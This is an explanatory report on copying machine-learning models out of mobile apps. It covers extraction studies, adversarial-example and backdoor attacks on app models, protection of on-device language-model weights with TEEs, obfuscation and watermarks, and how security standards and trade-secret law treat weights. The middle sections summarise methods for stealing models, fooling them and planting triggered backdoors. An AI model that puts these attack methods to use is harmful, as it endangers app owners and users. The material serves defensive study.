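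Many models in apps also cost their developers little or nothing. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, searched 62,822 Google Play apps in image-related categories and found 267 models in the format of TensorFlow Lite, Google's framework for phones. Of these, 182 were identical models from Google's Mobile Vision software. An app's developer loses nothing when one of them is copied, because the developer did not make it. Of the other 85 models, 43 closely resembled public models in structure, although the paper's conclusion gives a higher share. Developers commonly start from a public model and train only its last layers on their own data, which costs much less than the imagined five-person project.

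Fernleaf, the invented plant app, could have a model of this kind. Its developer might have spent months collecting photographs of rare plants, or an afternoon adapting MobileNet to a public photo collection. The model files from these two approaches could be the same size, and no one could tell from their entropy which was worth more.

### DeMistify and later counts

In *DeMistify*, presented in 2024, Ren, Zuo and colleagues tried both to copy models from apps and to get the copies to work. They started with 427,471 popular free apps on Google Play as of September 2021, about nine times as many as Sun and colleagues. Their software flagged 2,207 apps, and after checking each by hand they kept 1,511 with working on-device models. These apps contained 15,435 models, about ten each.

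Their tool, DeMistify, runs the model through the app's own code, so it does not need to interpret the model file. It finds the native code that runs the model, traces which parts of the app's Java code call it, and works out what input those parts need. It then runs that section of the app on a phone with a picture or other input that the researchers supply. The method produced the expected results in 1,250 of the 1,511 apps (83%). Shortened class and method names did not prevent it, because the tool follows the connections between parts of the code, not their names.

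The success rate depended on how the app stored its models:

| Storage | Apps | Apps in which DeMistify ran the models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard format, no encryption | 401 | 274 (68%) |
| Custom format | 1,025 | 940 (92%) |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 (45%) |

The last column adds up to 1,252, two more than the paper's total. A custom format stops people from opening the file in ordinary software, but it made no difference to a tool that read it with the app's own code. Encryption should not have made much difference either, since the app decrypts the model itself. Those 85 apps may have had other defences, and they are too few to settle the question.

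DeMistify's 83% is not directly comparable with Sun's 66%, because ModelXtractor took the decrypted model out of the app for the researchers to study, whereas DeMistify left the model in place and ran queries on it. That may be enough for someone who wants to use the model for free, but it does not by itself produce a weights file that can run elsewhere.

No later count of models copied from Android apps seems to match this scale. In *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, Li, Dang and colleagues searched more than 7.2 million apps and identified 56,682 that use AI. That total includes apps that rely on a company's servers, so it is not a count of copied models. According to *LLMAID* (2025), a paper on identifying AI features in apps, Li, Dang and colleagues also concluded that developers seldom update their models and do not protect them carefully.

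A 2025 experiment on backdoors, described below, took 89 models from 38,387 Android apps, but it looked for only two of Google's formats. The newest census, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), covers the models Apple builds into its operating systems, not those in apps. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models from compiled programs, still cites the 41% and 66% from Sun and colleagues. Those figures describe apps from 2020 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how developers protect models in 2026.

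The counts also do not form a trend, because each team searched different stores for different kinds of file:

| Study | Apps searched | Apps with models found | Models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 16,500 | 71 | 176 |
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 | 1,468 | 6,522 |
| Huang and colleagues | 62,822 | 101 | 267 |
| Ren and colleagues | 427,471 | 1,511 | 15,435 |

### Why a copied file may not work

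A provider API key usually works as it is because the provider's servers do everything else, but a model file is only one part of a working feature. Someone who copies Fernleaf's plant model gets the weights, the network's structure, and usually the size and type of input it accepts. The file may not record how the app prepares a photograph, for example the crop, the order of the colours, or the range of numbers used for brightness. If the copier gets these wrong, the model will often run without an error but identify the plants incorrectly.

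The output can be just as hard to interpret. An image classifier normally returns a list of scores, one for each category, and the category names are in a separate file. Without Fernleaf's list of plant names, someone who copied the model learns only that the photograph probably shows category 212. In the 2025 experiment, researchers could establish the purpose and category names of only 11 of 40 image classifiers from real apps.

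Models that do not work on pictures can be even harder to reuse. Sun and colleagues found a malware detector whose developer had left the model unencrypted but encrypted the list of more than 1,000 app characteristics it takes as input. Without that list, someone who copied the model would not know what any of the input numbers meant. The team recovered the list from the running app, which made the model usable. DeMistify failed on two apps because the researchers had no suitable input for them. One of the apps needed recordings of a heart's electrical activity.

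A feature may also depend on several models working in sequence. A face-recognition app might use one model to find the face, another to align it and a third to compare it with a stored photograph, with ordinary code connecting them. If someone copied only the third model, it would fail on most photographs.

The file format also limits what someone can do with a copied model. Apps usually contain a version made for running, not training, and *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) explains that Google no longer maintains a tool for converting TensorFlow Lite files back into a trainable form. Someone could therefore use such a file but not easily adapt it. This limit can be overcome with effort. By 2025, researchers had rebuilt trainable versions of several app models by copying their structure and weights layer by layer.

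These difficulties reduce the number of people who can use a copied model more than they protect the model. Everything the model needs must be on the phone or reach it while the app runs, or the feature would not work. Sun and colleagues estimated that over 81% of the apps they studied had directly usable models, because the models took ordinary images or video and ran on common frameworks. For the rest, DeMistify suggests that a copier can often let the app do the preparation.

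### Pictures that fool an app's model

An attacker can use a copied model to make the original give wrong answers. The best-known method is an adversarial example, an input altered so slightly that people do not notice, but enough to make the model answer incorrectly. The weights let the attacker calculate which changes will have the most effect, rather than having to guess or send the model many test inputs.

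Huang and colleagues tested this on ten models from Android apps, including ones that identified plants, spoiled fruit, traffic conditions and skin cancers. All ten were adapted from versions of MobileNet. The team extracted each model, identified the public model it came from, used that public model to design the altered pictures, and then gave the pictures to the app's model. This required access to the model file in the app but not the ability to train the model.

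The team reported success against all ten models, but on average only 23% of the attempts worked, compared with 7% when the team based the attack on a randomly chosen public model. The average was 4% for the fruit model and 57% for the skin-cancer model. The researchers used 11 attack methods and only ten pictures per model, and counted an attempt only if people could not see that the picture had been altered.

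The skin-cancer model also most closely resembled the public model it was adapted from. Across the ten models, the attack worked better when the resemblance was closer, although ten models are too few to measure the relationship precisely. Adapting a public model saves a developer money but makes the app easier to deceive, even if the attacker doesn't use the developer's own weights to design the attack. Encrypting the file would still help a little by making the original public model harder to identify.

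Huang and Chen improved the method in 2022. They retrained the public parent to imitate how the app's model recognised one category, then used the imitation to design the pictures. They reported successful attacks on 38 of 53 apps (72%) whose models had public parents. The attacker needed the app's model in order to find its parent, and could use the app's list of category names to look for suitable training pictures.

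DeMistify also makes it easier to train an imitation of an app's model, because someone who can run the model on their own phone can query it as often as they like. Ren and colleagues ran thousands of pictures of faces through one app's smile detector and trained an imitation on its outputs. Altered pictures designed using the imitation fooled the original 11% of the time when the imitation had 3,000 training pictures and 42% of the time when it had 24,000.

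The possible harm depends on who supplies the input. Someone photographing their own skin has no reason to fool the app, but someone applying for a loan under another name has a reason to fool a face check. Sun and colleagues found more than 100 banking and loan apps with on-device models. They argue that leaked models would make identity fraud easier, but they did not try to defeat any of these checks. A bank can also repeat the check on its own server. In the experiments on pictures, researchers fed altered images directly to the models, while a real attacker would have to get the same effect through a phone's camera.

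### Backdoors in altered models

Someone who has a model file can also change how the model behaves, for example by adding a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden change that affects the model's output only when the input contains a particular signal, called a trigger. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) added backdoors to the 11 classifiers whose purpose and categories they could identify. These models recognised things including traffic signs, banknotes, eye diseases and pneumonia.

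The researchers rebuilt a trainable version of each model and collected their own pictures for its categories because they did not have the original training data. They hid a faint pattern in some pictures, relabelled those pictures with the answer they wanted, and continued training. The pattern was different for every picture, which makes it harder to detect.

The altered models gave the attacker's chosen answer for 96.4% of the pictures with a trigger. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures barely fell, from 91.22% to 91.15%, so a user or a developer running routine tests would probably not notice the change. A much simpler method, which also depended on access to the weights, put a white square in the corner of the picture and worked 95.3% of the time. The new method's main advantage is therefore that people cannot see its trigger.

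This attack requires much more access than copying a file. The attacker has to put the altered model into the app on the victim's device. Changing the model on the attacker's own phone affects nobody else, and Android will not install a modified package as an update to the original because the signature no longer matches. The attacker would have to persuade people to install a repackaged app, break into the server that an app downloads its model from, or gain control of the victim's device. Wei, Fan and colleagues assumed that the replacement would succeed and ran their tests on a server.

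An attacker who controlled a victim's app might have easier ways to cause harm, such as stealing passwords. A backdoored model makes more sense when the attacker wants to change the model's decisions, as in the researchers' example of a security camera that checks for weapons but fails to report a rifle when the trigger is present.

### Evidence of misuse outside research

None of these studies reports a confirmed case of a criminal or competitor using a model copied from an app. The closest evidence is from Sun and colleagues, who found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same model licence. One licence was in the apps of 12 companies. Sellers such as SenseTime give each customer a licence file, which their software checks before decrypting the model. Customers usually ship this file inside the app, so anyone who copies the model can copy the licence too.

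They consider this a sign of illegal use, but one contractor may have built apps for several companies, or the companies may have belonged to the same group. The paper does not report asking the sellers. Huang and colleagues also found seven pairs of identical models in different apps, and say the developers may have used the same public model or taken one from another app.

Misuse of a model is also harder to notice than misuse of a key, because running a copied model adds no requests or charges to its owner's account. A competitor could run the copy on a private server, or train it further until its weights no longer match the original. A hidden watermark can help owners prove where a model came from, but they first have to find the copy. Sun and colleagues called for better ways to detect copied models, especially retrained ones.

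The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for API keys. Thefts could still be rare, because many of these models are worth little to a thief. Free alternatives exist for common tasks such as detecting faces and reading text, and adapting one may take less work than working out what input someone else's model expects. A thief has the strongest reason to copy a model trained on data nobody else could get, and a count of unprotected files cannot show how many such models there are.

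## Protecting the weights of language models on phones

Most models that researchers have copied from Android apps were small vision models, with a median size of 1.6 MB in the earliest count. A language model can be about a thousand times larger, which affects where a phone stores it and which protections are practical.

### Where a phone stores a language model

Language models reach phones in three ways, and only one of them puts the weights in the app's package:

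| How the model reaches the phone | Who supplies it | What the app's package contains |
|---|---|---|
| With the app | The developer | The weights |
| By download after installation | The developer | Code that fetches and runs the model |
| With the operating system | Google or another system maker | Code that sends requests to a system service |

According to Android Developers' *Play for On-device AI (beta)*, Google Play can deliver a developer's own model when the user installs the app, just afterwards, or when the app requests it. With install-time delivery, the phone installs the model as an APK, so anyone who collects all the app's package files also has the weights. A model delivered later isn't in those files, but it is still stored on the phone, where an owner who controls the operating system can read it.

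*Delivering Large LLMs via Google Play AI Pack* (2026), a developer's account of trying this service, gives limits of 1,500 MB for each model pack and 4,000 MB for all of an app's packs, measured after compression. The developer's language models exceeded both limits.

Android's own language model, Gemini Nano, runs in a system service called AICore, which also downloads and updates it (Android Developers, *Gemini Nano*). Apps send requests to AICore, so their developers don't have to ship a model. Over 140 million devices had Gemini Nano as of April 2026 (Android Developers Blog, 2026). Decompiling an app that uses it may reveal the developer's prompts, but not the weights. Keeping the weights in a system service does not put them out of reach, since researchers have already made a census of the models in Apple's operating systems.

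Developers can use other open models on phones without Gemini Nano (Android Developers Blog, 2025). They can run their own model with LiteRT-LM, Google's software for running language models on devices, according to a talk by Google staff (AI Engineer, 2026). Developers who do this have to deliver the weights themselves.

### How much of the model is secret

Many language models small enough to run on a phone are open-weight. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma as examples. Someone who copies an unmodified Gemma file out of an app gets only what they could have downloaded from Google.

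Extracting even the model in the operating system may reveal little that isn't already public. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) describes Gemma 4 as an open model and the foundation for the next generation of Gemini Nano. *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (9to5Google, 2026) matches the two versions of Gemini Nano 4 to two sizes of Gemma 4. Anyone who extracted Gemini Nano 4 would therefore gain only the changes Google made to adapt Gemma 4 to phones.

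An app developer can also add private information to a public model through fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on new examples. Suppose the developer of Fernleaf, the invented plant app, wants it to answer questions without a server. The developer fine-tunes Gemma on ten years of questions that botanists answered for the company. Anyone can download Gemma, but nobody else has those answers, so the secret is the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights.

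Fine-tuning may alter every weight slightly, or it may leave the weights unchanged and store the adjustments in a small separate file called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The adapter represents the adjustment to a large table of weights as the product of two narrow tables. A layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs has about 4.2 million weights. If each narrow table is 2,048 by 8, the adapter for that layer has about 33,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Google uses a small adapter on top of Gemini Nano for each specialised feature, such as summarising text, according to InfoQ (2025).

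If Fernleaf shipped its fine-tuning as an adapter, a thief would need only that file, because the rest of the model is public. The adapter might take up a few megabytes, which is small for a model but much larger than an API key.

### Why secure key storage cannot protect a whole model

A language model with 3 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 1.5 GB, which would just about fill one of Google Play's model packs. The model is 30 million times larger than a 50-character provider API key, which takes up 50 bytes.

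The Android Keystore can protect a model indirectly. The developer encrypts the weights, and the Keystore guards the key that decrypts them. Someone who copies the encrypted file to another phone can't use it.

But the processor needs the decrypted weights constantly, because a typical language model uses nearly all of them to generate each token (a word or part of a word). For a 200-token answer, the processor would read the 1.5 GB model 200 times, or 300 GB in all.

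Decrypting the weights inside the Keystore's hardware would be far too slow to do even once. At the speed Blessing and colleagues measured on a Pixel 8, 1.5 GB would take about 20 minutes, although larger requests might run somewhat faster. The main processor is much faster, and four cores decrypted 8 GB in 1.3 seconds on the development board that Wu and colleagues used. But decrypting on the main processor leaves the weights in ordinary memory, where Sun and colleagues found the decrypted models of 18 apps.

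Giving weights the same protection as a Keystore key would mean doing all the model's calculations inside protected hardware.

### Running the whole model in a trusted execution environment

FlexServe is an attempt to protect a language model's weights with TrustZone, the usual trusted execution environment (TEE) on phones with Arm processors. TrustZone divides the processor into a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, whose memory Android cannot read. Wu and colleagues assume that an attacker has taken over Android's kernel, the core of the operating system. They consider this realistic because the Linux kernel under Android has about 40 million lines of code and a long record of security flaws.

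TrustZone was made for small jobs such as handling keys, and a language model needs much more memory. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes 7.5 GB. TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous blocks of memory. Permanently reserving 8 GB would leave less for other apps, and a OnePlus 12 phone with 16 GB was already using 8.83 GB just after starting up. Reserving the memory only when needed took 6.44 seconds on the development board, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory.

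The other difficulty is that phones normally assign the neural processing unit (NPU), which speeds up the model's calculations, to Android. The secure world therefore has to use the slower main processor. For a 128-token prompt, these calculations took 30.06 seconds on the main processor and 1.94 seconds on the NPU.

FlexServe separates permission to manage memory from permission to read it. Android can still give memory to the model and reclaim it when another app needs it, but a small program running beneath Android stops Android from reading that memory while the model is using it. FlexServe erases the memory before returning it. The same program can reserve the NPU for the secure world in about 0.2 milliseconds.

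Wu and colleagues report that the first token of a reply appeared 10.05 times as fast as in a simple TEE design and 2.44 times as fast as in an optimised one. These figures turn out to be averages of three experiments:

| Experiment | Compared with the simple design | Compared with the optimised design |
|---|---|---|
| Reply from a model not yet in memory | 7.15 times as fast | 1.85 times as fast |
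| Reply with some data already in memory | 8.84 times as fast | 2.53 times as fast |
| Tasks that use several models in turn | 14.15 times as fast | 2.94 times as fast |

The third experiment timed long tasks, not just the start of one reply, so the averages overstate the gain for someone asking a single question. The paper also calls the 2.53 a maximum, but the overall 2.44 is correct only if 2.53 is an average.

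Both comparisons are with other protected designs, but the comparison with an unprotected model matters more to a developer deciding whether to protect a model at all. For the 128-token prompt, FlexServe took 2.8 seconds of computing before the first token, or 3.3 seconds while the processor was also decrypting weights, compared with the 1.94 seconds above. Users might notice less of a difference, because reading 8 GB from storage takes over three seconds with or without protection. FlexServe then wrote the rest of the reply about 3% more slowly than an unprotected model. Other programs on the board kept 97.2% of their normal speed.

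The results are strong evidence that a TEE can run a language model at a usable speed, but they come from a development board. The maker's NPU software was closed, so the team used a version that outsiders had reverse-engineered. The device maker must also sign the part of FlexServe that runs the model, so Fernleaf's developer could not add it to an app and would have to wait for phone makers to offer something similar.

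FlexServe does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which are signals such as timing or power use that can reveal what a chip is doing. This gap matters more when the attacker is the phone's owner, who has the device in hand, than when it is malware. A TEE also does not stop the owner from asking the model many questions and training an imitation on the answers.

Wu and colleagues justify the protection partly by the cost of training language models, which is often millions of dollars. But FlexServe supports the Llama 3 and Qwen3 series, which anyone can download, so the case for protecting weights is strongest for privately fine-tuned models. Even with a public model, FlexServe prevents malware that controls Android from reading the conversation data that the model keeps in protected memory. Such malware could still read an ordinary app's questions and answers as they pass through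 Android.

### Disguising the weights and keeping a small secret

Another approach does most of the computation outside the TEE. The TEE disguises the weights and sends them to the phone's graphics or neural processor, which does the heavy multiplication. The TEE then corrects the result.

For example, suppose a calculation multiplies the inputs 2 and 3 by the weights 4 and 5 and adds the products, giving 23. The TEE multiplies both weights by a secret number, say 10, and gives the outside processor 40 and 50 instead of the real weights. The outside processor returns 230, and the TEE divides by 10 to get 23.

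Let *X* be the inputs, *W* the weights and *D* a table of secret scaling factors, one for each column of *W*. The processor outside the TEE receives *WD* and returns *XWD*, and the TEE undoes the scaling to get *XW*. If *X* and *W* are both 768 by 768, the multiplication takes about 453 million steps and the correction about 590,000.

Keeping the TEE's work small limits how well the method can hide the weights. Adding an unrelated random number to every weight would hide them well, but removing those numbers would take the TEE as much work as running the original calculation. Practical schemes instead scale or reorder the columns, alter a few scattered weights, or add a pattern that the TEE can calculate with little work. All of these changes leave regularities in the weights. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, an attacker can also use the public version as a guide to the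 original values.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the weight disguises of seven published schemes can be described using these four kinds of change. They tested five of the schemes, and a combination of all four changes, on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. Each model was a private version of a public model, fine-tuned to classify text or images. They assumed that the attacker had the public model and at most 1% of the training data.

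| What the attacker starts with | Average accuracy of the attacker's model |
|---|---|
| The private model's real weights | 91.1% |
| Weights recovered from the published disguises | 90.0% to 90.6% |
| The public model only | 62.5% |
| Disguised weights, used as they are | 39.6% to 41.1% |

The schemes looked secure because training from the disguised weights gave a worse model than starting from the public one, as the last row shows. But once the researchers undid the disguise, their copies were almost as good as the originals. They also found that changing the disguise more often can weaken it, because an observer can then compare several disguised versions of the same weights.

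NNSplitter, one of the tested schemes, alters about 0.002% of a model's weights and keeps the correct values in trusted hardware. For a model with 3 billion weights, that would be 60,000 values, or about 30 KB at four bits each. According to Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security for AI on phones, a model without those values was only 10% accurate. However, Zhou and colleagues' copies of models protected by this scheme reached 90.5%, so keeping the values secret was not enough to protect the models. Unlike an API key, which a provider rejects if one character is wrong, a model with a few wrong weights still contains nearly everything it learned, and someone may be able to repair it.

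Zhou and colleagues then designed a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns together. It reduced the copies' average accuracy to 62.2%, about what an attacker would get from the public model alone, but results varied widely. Copies of the Qwen model with half a billion weights beat that baseline by 9 points on one task and 16 on another, so the disguise may still have leaked something useful. On an image task, the copies did 15 points worse than the baseline.

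The researchers tested the new disguise only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to it, and they do not claim that the disguise is secure in general. Earlier schemes also looked safe until someone designed an attack for them.

The team's prototype was also slow. One of the 12 blocks in a small language model took 903 milliseconds to process 768 tokens, and the graphics processor's calculations took only about 5 of those milliseconds. Nearly all the time went to disguising data, moving it and correcting the results. A careful implementation would be faster, because the prototype used Python and general-purpose connections between programs. The prototype took about as long as older schemes, so the stronger disguise is not the main reason for the delay.

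Software can also disguise a model without a TEE. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe ModelObfuscator, which renames parts of a model, hides its weights in code and adds misleading structure. It slowed models by only about 1% but increased their memory use by about 20%. Later work found that it did not protect a model from someone observing the running app. With a successor, DynaMO, the share of weights an attacker could extract fell from 98.76% to 52.52%.

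Another tool, MMGuard, ties a model to its app, so the model's output is correct only with a key derived from the app's signature. It worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's startup. The check runs in the app's own code, which someone can study and alter like the rest of the app.

### Marking a model to identify copies

A watermark helps a model's owner identify copies but does not prevent copying. The owner uses the same technique as a backdoor, changing the model so that it gives an unexpected answer to inputs containing a secret pattern. If a suspected copy gives the same answers, the owner has evidence of where it came from.

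Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *THEMIS*, a tool that adds watermarks to models in finished apps. They intend it for app stores, because most app developers don't know how to watermark a model. THEMIS takes the model out of the app, rebuilds it in an editable form, calculates new weights for its last layers without training, and puts it back.

The researchers tested three image models on four sets of pictures, and the watermark worked on more than 80% of the marked pictures in every case. They counted a model as a copy if it gave the secret answer at least 40% of the time, a threshold they chose by comparing 100 watermarked models with 100 unmarked ones. The watermark also survived when they trained imitations of the models, the only removal method they tested.

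The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs depended on how much the person adding the watermark knew about the model. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when that person had plenty of suitable pictures, and by 3.5 to 12.8 points when they lacked even the list of categories. An app store would often lack that list, and few developers would accept a loss that large to make theft easier to prove.

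In a trial, THEMIS watermarked the models of 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81.14%). This figure measures how often the tool could add a working watermark without breaking the app, not how often it would detect a stolen model. Most failures occurred because the app would not run after modification or because the tool could not extract its encrypted models.

One of the apps identifies skin cancers and has over 100,000 downloads. After watermarking, its model labelled a picture of a melanoma containing the secret pattern as a vascular lesion. Anyone who learned the pattern could deliberately cause the same mistake, which makes a watermark riskier in a medical app than in a photo filter.

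The evidence does not yet cover language models that write text. Besides image models, Huang, Zheng and colleagues tested only two small text classifiers, in which more than 85% of the marked inputs gave the expected answer. They say a watermark may stop working if a thief converts the model to another format or changes how an app presents its answers. The owner must also be able to send inputs to the suspected copy, which is impossible if a competitor uses the model only internally.

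### What phones use now

Protections in common use today are much simpler than the ones in these papers. The 403 apps in the THEMIS trial contained 1,366 models in Google's TensorFlow Lite format, and only 21 (1.5%) were encrypted. This suggests that most developers still leave their models as unencrypted files, though 1.5% is a share of models and so is not comparable with the 26% of Google Play apps in which Sun and colleagues found encryption.

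Google isolates AICore with software. Most other apps cannot connect to it directly, according to Android Developers, and it has no internet access of its own. A separate program with published source code handles its downloads. Google presents these measures as protection for the user's data. They might not stop a phone owner who controls the operating system from getting the weights.

Running models in a TEE is still mostly a research subject. A survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues lists 19 systems that protect on-device models with a TEE, and describes only three as designed for language models. With one of these, TZ-LLM, a model took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to begin its reply than an unprotected model. The survey found no widely adopted way for developers to run models in a phone's TEE. Such a system would have to support many file formats, AI frameworks and types of processor. THEMIS's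 developers also cite the difficulty of supporting outside developers' models as an obstacle.

Research on defences has concentrated on theft more than on other threats. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. About half of the defence papers dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. None of the defence papers dealt with adversarial examples, the subject of about a third of the attack papers. According to the review, researchers have repeatedly found ways around both software and hardware isolation.

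Phones may not offer more protection partly because demand is low. A developer who ships an unmodified open-weight model has no secret weights to protect, and one who uses Gemini Nano ships no weights at all. Developers who fine-tune a model on valuable private data have the most to gain from protection, but they can keep the model on a server instead. Their users then need a connection and have to send their questions to the company.

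Google already supports a compromise for its own models, in which an app runs Gemini Nano on the phone and uses a larger Gemini model in the cloud when necessary. Fernleaf could similarly run a public model on the phone for common questions and keep the botanists' model on its server for difficult ones.

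## How security standards and trade-secret law treat keys and weights

Fernleaf's developer might still decide to ship the botanists' model inside the app. Anyone could then copy the model, and the developer could not revoke the copies. The developer would want to know whether copying it broke any rule. Security standards have a precise category for an exposed API key but much looser ones for exposed weights. Trade-secret law can protect weights, but it gives people some leeway to take apart a product they lawfully have.

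### A model file tested against CWE-798

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), run by the American non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws. Analysts use its numbers to label vulnerability reports. *CWE-798* covers any product that "contains hard-coded credentials, such as a password or cryptographic key". MITRE describes two variants. In the inbound variant, the product checks what someone enters against a built-in credential, such as a default administrator password. In the outbound variant, it uses a built-in credential to connect to another system.

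| Part of the entry | Provider API key in an app | Model file in an app |
|---|---|---|
| The product contains it | Yes | Yes |
| It is the same in every installation | Yes | Usually |
| It is a credential | Yes, the provider's server accepts it | No, no system accepts weights as proof of identity |
| Inbound: the product checks input against it | No | No |
| Outbound: the product connects to another system with it | Yes | No |

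A model file does not count as a hardcoded credential because it is not a credential. Even when a model takes part in authentication, such as when a banking app compares a customer's face with a stored photograph, the credential is the customer's face, which the developer did not write into the app.

MITRE's remedies don't carry over well either. For software that connects to a server, it suggests passwords or keys that change automatically, limits on what the server lets them do, and time-stamped messages that an eavesdropper can't reuse, though it warns that none is a complete solution. All of them need a server that checks each request, and no server checks a copied model when it runs. MITRE also recommends keeping outbound credentials in an encrypted file that other users of the same machine can't open, but on a phone the attacker may be the phone's owner.

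Encrypting a model can introduce a new catalogued weakness. If Fernleaf encrypts its model and puts the decryption key in the code, an analyst could report that key under CWE-321, which covers hardcoded cryptographic keys, although the encrypted model is harder to copy than a plain one. The plain file fits better under CWE-312, which covers sensitive information stored in readable form. That entry applies only if the weights are sensitive, so it would not cover an unmodified open-weight model.

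Credentials in client software, by contrast, are routinely classified under CWE-798. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 2,333 vulnerabilities in that category. One from June 2026 concerns Worksnaps, whose client program contained Amazon cloud keys with the account owner's full permissions. The keys gave access to stored screenshots of users' desktops.

### OWASP's entries on credentials and model theft

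The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes separate top-ten lists of risks for mobile apps and for machine learning. Improper credential usage comes first in the *Mobile Top 10*. The security company Strobes, in its summary *OWASP Mobile Top 10 Vulnerabilities 2025*, lists credentials in an app's code or configuration files as the first sign of the problem. The remedy is to leave them out, give the app revocable access tokens instead, and replace keys regularly. Mykhaylova, Fedynyshyn and Platonenko point out in *Hardcoded credentials in Android apps* that a key is harder to replace once it is in an app, because the developer has to update it by hand.

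OWASP (2023) defines model theft in its machine-learning list as an attacker gaining access to a model's parameters, or weights. It recommends encryption, access control, obfuscation, watermarks, monitoring, backups, and legal protection such as patents or trade secrets.

The advice on credentials assumes that a developer can replace whatever leaks, but the advice on models has no equivalent step. After someone has copied a model, watermarks and legal protection are the main measures that can still help. Backups can restore a lost model but do not help against copying, which leaves the original in place. Access control, such as two-factor authentication, can keep strangers away from a model on a company's server but does little for a file on every customer's phone. OWASP was partly considering shipped software, since its example is a competitor who disassembles a program to recreate the model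 in it.

Another entry in the mobile list, *M7* on insufficient binary protections, does include both commercial API keys and pre-trained AI models among the valuable things an attacker may find in an app. The entry concerns how easily someone can take the app apart, so it covers both without treating a model as a credential.

OWASP has not replaced either list. Its project page still shows the 2024 mobile list, and the "2025" list that Strobes describes is that same list. The machine-learning list is a draft, version 0.3. OWASP has released newer mobile documents, including the first full version of its catalogue of app weaknesses and the second version of its testing guide, which NowSecure, a mobile security company, covered in September 2026.

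OWASP's separate list for language-model applications has changed more. In the first edition, *LLM10* covered both copying a model's weights and imitating the model through queries, and most of its remedies concerned access to a company's own model store. The 2025 edition replaced it with an entry on unbounded consumption, which treats imitation mainly as a form of excessive use, an approach that suits a model on a server better than one on a phone.

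*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, calls weights core intellectual property. It recommends encryption, access controls and version monitoring, and lists both of OWASP's model-theft entries among the threats that can be reduced by restricting access.

### What makes weights a trade secret

The main American trade-secret statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The European Union adopted its Trade Secrets Directive the same year, and member states apply it through their own laws. Under both, information qualifies as a trade secret only if it is secret, has economic value because it is secret, and has an owner who took reasonable steps to protect it.

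The American Act requires "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the Directive requires reasonable steps under the circumstances, but neither lists specific steps. Courts consider factors such as confidentiality agreements, access restrictions, and whether the effort was proportionate to the information's value. Perfect secrecy is not required.

Privately trained weights can qualify as a trade secret. The Act covers technical information in any form, including programs and codes. The Directive protects information that is secret as a whole even if its parts are not, which suits a weights file, whose individual numbers mean nothing alone. An unmodified copy of Gemma can't be a trade secret because Google publishes it. If Fernleaf fine-tunes Gemma and stores the changes in an adapter, the adapter could still qualify.

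Companies can often keep their source code a trade secret while selling the compiled program, because customers can't easily recover the source from it. This reasoning applies much less to weights, because the customer receives the complete set of numbers in the form the model uses. The company holds back nothing more valuable except the training data and methods.

### Reverse engineering a product someone lawfully has

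The owner of a trade secret can act only against people who obtained, used or disclosed it wrongfully. Under the American Act, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy, but expressly exclude reverse engineering. Under Article 3 of the Directive, people may obtain a secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is available to the public or lawfully in their possession.

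An app on one's own phone looks like such a product, but copying a model out of it may not be reverse engineering in the usual sense. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court described reverse engineering as starting with a known product and "working backward to divine the process which aided in its development". Someone who unzips Fernleaf and copies its plant model gets the product without learning anything about how the botanists' data shaped it.

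An owner could use that distinction to argue that the exception doesn't cover wholesale copying. The copier could answer that the Act also excludes "any other lawful means of acquisition", and that opening a file one was given is lawful. In most industries, copyright or patent law would determine whether a competitor may duplicate a product, so courts have seldom had to decide this under trade-secret law, but copyright may not protect weights.

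### Plain, encrypted and licensed weights

No published court decision appears to have applied either law to a model file taken from an app, so the likely outcomes below are based on the wording of the laws and on cases about other products.

| How the developer ships the weights | Reasonable secrecy measure? | May the phone's owner extract them? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain file | Probably not | Probably, in both the US and the EU |
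| Encrypted file, with the decryption key in the app | Probably | Unclear in both |
| Under a licence that forbids reverse engineering | Helps, but may not be enough alone | US: probably not a trade-secret violation, but a possible breach of contract. EU: disputed |

Developers who ship a model as a plain file, as many do with on-device models, have the weakest trade-secret case. Anyone with a ZIP program can extract the file, so it is hard to identify any measure that kept it secret. The test under the Directive is whether the information is readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, and a machine-learning engineer would find the file in minutes. Arguing that ordinary users don't know the model is there would therefore not help the developer much.

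Encryption is much better evidence of an effort to keep the weights secret. It does not have to be unbreakable, although a court might discount it heavily if the decryption key is stored in plain text beside the file. It is less clear whether breaking the encryption is improper. The American list of improper means does not mention decryption, and a person who studies how an app on their own phone decrypts a file could call that reverse engineering.

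Article 4 of the Directive gives the owner two arguments. It forbids the unauthorised copying of electronic files lawfully under the owner's control, but a developer has limited control over a file on a customer's phone. It also forbids any other conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices", which is broad enough to cover a competitor who breaks encryption to reuse a rival's model.

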